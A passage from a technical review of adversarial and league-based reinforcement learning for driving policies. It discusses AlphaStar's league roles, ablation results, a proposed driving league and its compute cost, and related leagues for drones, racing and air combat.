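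Once the normal drivers have learned to handle an attack, their uncertainty falls and the attack stops earning a bonus, which gives the probing agents a reason to look for new attacks. Uncertainty does track danger here, since agents failed 15.0% of the time in the most uncertain tenth of cases and 1.0% of the time in the least uncertain tenth. But a policy can be confidently wrong, for example about an attack it has forgotten, and this reward would then give the probing agents little reason to return to that attack.

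The policy trained on recorded scenes from Waymo, and Marvi and colleagues tested it on two other datasets without further training. Results for ordinary self-play and for their method, in percent, were:

| Test data | Score, ordinary self-play | Score, with probing | Collisions, ordinary self-play | Collisions, with probing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 99.29 | 99.41 | 1.92 | 2.25 |
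| nuPlan | 97.97 | 99.12 | 9.61 | 9.53 |
| Argoverse 2 | 78.03 | 82.39 | 9.66 | 9.84 |

The gain comes from the policy reaching its destination more often, while collisions hardly change on the new datasets and rise slightly on Waymo. Marvi and colleagues define the score as the share of cases that reach the goal without a collision, but a 99.12% score and a 9.53% collision rate can't both be shares of the same cases, so the scores need some caution.

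Raising the share of probing agents from a quarter to a half barely changed the Waymo score (99.40% and 99.41%), but raising it to three quarters lowered the score to 99.04%. Marvi and colleagues conclude that the variety of probing behaviour matters more than the number of probing agents. This comparison changed only the number, so the role of variety is their interpretation. The probing agents also need their role as an input. Without it, the score fell to 99.18%, slightly below ordinary self-play.

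None of these tests includes an attacker. In the nuPlan and Argoverse 2 tests, the surrounding vehicles follow recorded paths, and in the Waymo tests every agent drives normally. Training new adversaries against the frozen policy, as Kuutti and colleagues did, would show whether probing also makes the car harder to attack.

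## League training

*League training* combines an opponent buffer, which preserves old attacks, with a group of adversaries that look for new ones. It keeps a growing store of frozen policies, called the *league*, and trains several learners that differ mainly in which opponents they face.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) introduced league training for AlphaStar in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. In StarCraft II, two players each pick one of three "races", which have different buildings and units, and then build bases and armies. AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

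### The three roles

Every learner starts as a copy of a network that imitates human players. From there, its role determines how it trains:

| Role | Plays against | Saves a copy to the league | Returns to the starting network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main agent | Current main agents and the whole league | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every save |
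| League exploiter | The whole league | After beating every league member in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a save, with a 25% chance |

The main agents are the policies that Vinyals and colleagues wanted to use. A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the current main agents, and a league exploiter looks for strategies that no league member can beat. Neither exploiter has to be robust itself. Resetting an exploiter to its starting network lets it try a different strategy instead of refining the last one.

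A newly restarted main exploiter would lose almost every game and learn little, so while its win rate is below 20%, it plays half its games against earlier versions of the main agents, chosen to be near its own level.

The main agents divide their games like this:

- 35% are against current main agents.
- 50% are against the whole league, with prioritised sampling that favours the opponents they lose to most.
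- 15% are against earlier main agents that they can no longer beat, and against past main exploiters. If there are no such opponents, these games go to the current main agents instead.

The 15% share directly counters forgetting, because an old main agent gets these extra games only once the current one starts losing to it. To apply the rule, the training system has to keep an up-to-date estimate of every learner's win rate against every league member, which is in effect a cross-play matrix.

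### What each part added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts in a smaller setting, with one map, one race and 10 billion training steps. They first left out the exploiters and changed only how main agents chose opponents:

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newest only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
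| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half newest, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

The last column is an average over training. Plain self-play produced a strong agent, but it lost more often than it won against at least one of its earlier versions. Fictitious self-play prevented most of that forgetting, but its agent was much weaker, probably because it spent many games on opponents it already beat. By the paper's rating formula, the plain self-play agent would beat the fictitious self-play agent 72% of the time. Training against a mix of the newest opponent and prioritised old ones gave the best result in both columns.

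They then added the exploiters:

| Learners in the league | Elo rating of the main agent | Performance of the whole league |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Plus main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Plus league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The last column measures how well a league's equilibrium mixture does against another population's. For the main agent alone, the total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning 67% of games against the version trained without exploiters.

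This comparison may overstate the benefit of training with exploiters, because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from an early stage of the full training run, and a main agent that trained with exploiters had practised against similar opponents. The test also included 17 agents that followed hand-picked strategies and had trained without exploiters. In the full run, the main agents improved steadily against those 17, which is better evidence that their skill carried over to unfamiliar opponents.

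Human data mattered more than the exploiters, and without it the rating fell from 1,540 to 149. A league is therefore unlikely to discover complicated strategies from a random start.

The full run also shows that cycling mostly involved exploiters. Among the saved policies for one race, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters outnumber main agents, so they would appear in most cycles by chance. But even if only one saved policy in ten were a main agent, about one in 1,000 random groups of three would contain only main agents, compared with about one in 15,000 of the cycles. The main agents therefore made fairly steady progress.

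### A league for driving

No one appears to have tested the following design in road traffic. It follows AlphaStar as closely as the driving problem allows:

1. Train a driving policy in ordinary traffic, and train a separate traffic model to imitate recorded vehicles. Every attacker starts as a copy of the traffic model.
2. Freeze the driving policy and train one *current-policy attacker* against it. If the attacker almost never succeeds, let it practise on earlier driving policies for part of the time.
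3. Train two *store-wide attackers* against all the saved driving policies, with more episodes against those they find hardest to crash.
4. Stop each attacker when it reaches a target or runs out of episodes. Save it if an expert driver can avoid its attacks. Reset the current-policy attacker to the traffic model every time, and each store-wide attacker with a 25% chance.
5. Train the driving policy on 40% ordinary traffic, 21% newest attackers, 30% prioritised attackers from the store, and 9% attackers it has forgotten how to handle.
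6. Save the driving policy, update the cross-play matrix and go back to step 2. The driving policy never resets.

The 40% in step 5 is a guess, and the other three shares divide the remaining 60% in AlphaStar's proportions. The newest attackers replace self-play, because a copy of the driving policy would be another careful driver. An attacker counts as forgotten if the current driving policy crashes against it much more often than an earlier one did. Ordinary traffic needs a fixed share because its collision rate is low, so prioritised sampling would almost never select it.

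Prioritised sampling can also teach a single driving policy to mix its manoeuvres. Suppose the store for the brake/swerve game contains one tailgater and one blocker, and each is sampled in proportion to the square of its current collision rate. If the car changes its braking probability in small steps, the probability settles at about 0.64, where tailgaters make up 7/12 of the attacks and neither manoeuvre has an advantage. The worst-case collision rate is then 0.42, close to the equilibrium's 0.39 and well below the 0.6 that results when both attackers appear equally often.

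This fits Vinyals and colleagues' description of prioritised sampling as a smooth approximation to optimising for the worst opponent. But prioritised sampling works only if the collision rates are up to date. If the sampling shares stay fixed during a long driving phase, the car goes back to switching between always braking and always swerving.

### What does not carry over from StarCraft

**The roles are asymmetric.** In StarCraft, any league member can play any other, but a driving league splits into a store of driving policies and a store of attackers. A store-wide attacker therefore trains only against versions of one driving policy, whereas AlphaStar's league exploiters faced a league that grew to almost 900 policies with many different strategies. If the saved driving policies all behave alike, the store-wide attackers do the same job as the current-policy attacker. Adding driving policies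 from other training runs would give the store-wide attackers more varied opponents.

*FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark built on fighting games, runs a separate league for each side. Each league has one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. Driving needs only the driving policy's league, because only that policy will be used. The attackers can have glaring weaknesses, and no agents need to be trained to find them.

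A win is not as well defined in driving as in StarCraft, where a game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. A driving episode can end without a collision because the car drove well, because it barely moved, or because the attacker hit a wall. AlphaStar's 70% win-rate threshold is also far too high for driving, where an attacker that causes a crash in 20% of episodes has already exposed a serious problem.

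Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with a similar problem. Three pursuing drones try to catch a fourth in a net, and drones on either side may crash. The pursuers' score in an episode is

$$\rho=\begin{cases}1-t/\tau & \text{if they catch the target at time } t,\\ 0 & \text{if they crash or the target escapes,}\\ 1 & \text{if the target crashes,}\end{cases}$$

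where $\tau$ is the time limit. The target's score is $1-\rho$. A quick catch counts for more than a slow one, and opponents that crash by themselves look easy, so prioritised sampling picks them less often. A driving version could use the share of the route that the car completes before an avoidable collision, and give it full marks if the attacker crashes alone.

**Some collisions are unavoidable.** This is a particular problem for the store-wide attackers, whose target is an attack that works on every saved driving policy. The easiest way to reach it may be to cause a crash that no driver could avoid, and prioritised sampling would then use that attack more than any other. The cross-play matrix can't distinguish such an attack from one that exposes a shared weakness, because both defeat every saved policy. The check in step 4 therefore needs a driver from outside the league, such as the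 rule-based expert that Mei and colleagues used.

Nie and colleagues have another partial solution. When they train their planner, they compare it with a frozen reference planner under the same attack. If both crash, the difference between them is small and has little effect on training. This limits the influence of unavoidable attacks, but also of avoidable ones that defeat both planners.

### What a small league would cost

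Suppose a league has one driving policy, one current-policy attacker and two store-wide attackers, the same mix that AlphaStar used for each race. The alternating pair has one driving policy and one adversary. The estimate assumes:

- 20 rounds, with 10,000 training episodes per round for every learner;
- episodes of 9 seconds, or 90 simulation steps;
- a league that saves all three attackers in every round, so that it finishes with 60 attackers and 20 driving policies;
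- 100 cross-play episodes for each of the 1,200 pairings, and 100 episodes with an expert driver for each attacker;
- no cross-play for the alternating pair.

| | Alternating pair | Small league |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Episodes to train the driving policy | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Episodes to train attackers | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Cross-play episodes | 0 | 120,000 |
| Episodes with an expert driver | 0 | 6,000 |
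| Total | 400,000 | 926,000 |
| Simulated hours | 1,000 | 2,315 |

Training the league takes 2.3 times as much compute as training the pair. If one machine handles 1,000 steps per second, including the network updates, the pair takes 10 hours and the league takes 23. The attackers can train in parallel, so extra machines would remove much of the difference in training time.

Two of the assumptions favour the league. The current-policy attacker starts over in every round, while the adversary in the pair builds on what it has learned. If the restarted attacker needs 30,000 episodes instead of 10,000, the league takes 3.3 times as much computation as the pair. The driving policy also gets only 700 episodes per round against each of the three newest attackers, compared with 6,000 against the one adversary in the pair, where the share of ordinary traffic is the same 40%. Tripling the driving phase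 as well would raise the league's computation to 4.3 times that of the pair.

*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes a smaller league for a football video game, with one main agent and one exploiter. The exploiter restarts in every generation and plays only the newest main agent. The driving equivalent is alternating training with an opponent buffer and an adversary that starts over each round. Under the assumptions above, this takes only about a tenth more training than the alternating pair, if the restarted adversary can learn an attack in 10,000 episodes.

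That condition may be hard to meet. AlphaStar used 12 learners with 32 of Google's TPU chips each for 44 days, or about 17,000 chip-days. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a smaller StarCraft II league, with 32 graphics processors for the main agent and eight for each exploiter. The team first copied AlphaStar's set-up, although their system generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30. They then added new kinds of exploiter, some of which search a narrower range of strategies or train for longer, and report that this made the league more varied and helped the main agent. A driving team with a small budget would probably need to make similar changes.

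### Leagues for drones, racing and air combat

A limited search found no league that trains a driving policy against adversarial road traffic. The closest examples involve other kinds of vehicles, and none uses the full set of exploiters.

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained racing drones with what they call league-play. In 75% of cases, a drone raced against saved versions of itself, with recent versions more likely to be chosen. Otherwise, its opponents came from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these had learned to fly alone and ignore other drones, and 16 came from a run in which four drones learned together.

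In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, the league policy completed more of the race on average than any other method, with an average lap of 4.96 seconds. Fictitious self-play completed about 80% of the race and took 5.06 seconds per lap. Policies trained alone were the fastest, at 4.93 seconds, but usually crashed before the finish.

The test opponents included policies trained alone and policies trained in groups of four, the two kinds in the league's fixed pool. The fictitious self-play policy had never trained against either kind, so the league policy had an advantage. In a fairer test, copies of the same policy raced each other. With four drones, the number used in training, both policies completed about 90% of the race. With more drones, the league policy did better, though its completion rate fell to 56% with eight.

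Geles and colleagues also report that the league policy crashed in 23.3% of cases, averaged over all group sizes, while policies trained alone crashed in 78.0%. Most of that difference probably comes simply from training with other drones. The policy also worked in the real world, where groups of four autonomous drones completed 91% of the race on average. Training took 27 hours on one consumer graphics card, not counting the time to train the fixed pool. However, the opponents were all trained to finish the race, and none was rewarded for making another drone crash.

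The two sides in Gavin and Bronz's experiment have opposing goals and, as in driving, different roles. Each side saves its past policies, and plays half its episodes against the newest opponent and half against prioritised older ones. Its turn ends only when it scores well enough against all the opponent's saved policies, whereas most alternating methods end a turn after a fixed number of steps or once training against the current opponent has converged. A driving policy could train on the same schedule, with a time limit in case some attack is impossible to avoid.

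They also trained both sides against the newest opponent only, and then tested the resulting policies against each other for 10,000 episodes per pairing. The pursuers' catch rates, in percent, were:

| Pursuers' training | Target trained against newest only | Target trained against newest and older |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newest only | 50.9 | 22.5 |
| Newest and older | 93.3 | 88.4 |

Training against older opponents made both sides much stronger. Averages account for 96% of the variation in the table, and the pursuers trained against older opponents did better against both targets, so the table shows a difference in general skill rather than a cycle. It includes no results for a policy against its own past opponents, so it can't show whether forgetting caused the gap. Training for 10 billion steps took about five and a half hours on one consumer graphics card, although at the reported simulation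 speed it would have taken nearly eight.

*Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) trains agents to make strategic decisions in a race, not to control the car. After each iteration, the agent with the highest Elo rating joins a pool of opponents, but only the pool's top-ranked members can appear in training. This rule would be poor for a driving league because an attacker that succeeds only against one unusual weakness would have a low overall rating and be excluded, although exploiters are meant to produce such specialists.

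*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "league-play" as the last of four training stages. Each policy meets opponents chosen at random from those produced by an earlier self-play stage. This makes its opponents more varied, but no learner searches specifically for its weaknesses.

### The case for and against a driving league

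The main attraction of a league is that developers can keep old tests while searching for new ones. The current-policy attacker is close to a fresh adversary because it restarts every round and trains against the frozen driving policy. Each round therefore gives developers a rough robustness test, which would require a separate experiment in plain alternating training. In AlphaStar's full run, the main exploiters became less successful over time, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust.

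However, the exploiters may also have failed because they didn't have enough time to find a harder weakness. Later work partly supports this. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives each exploiter a goal and reports that such exploiters are much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's. In driving, the goal could be a type of attack, such as cutting in from the left. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) addresses the same bottleneck by trying to reduce the amount of data an exploiter needs.

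A league also has many settings. The driving version above needs four episode shares, the number of attackers of each kind, a target and a time limit for each kind, a reset probability, a sampling rule and a test for unavoidable crashes. A bad choice can be hard to notice. For example, if the time limit is too short, the attackers fail and the driving policy appears robust. Comparing settings properly requires several complete training runs, which could easily take more compute than the league itself.

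A league also does not guarantee success against a new adversary. In the Go experiments, KataGo kept learning from games against earlier adversaries and still lost to the next one. The attackers in a driving league share a starting network, a reward and a training budget, so they are likely to miss the same attacks. The final test should therefore use an adversary with a different starting network, a different reward and a much larger training budget than any attacker in the league had.
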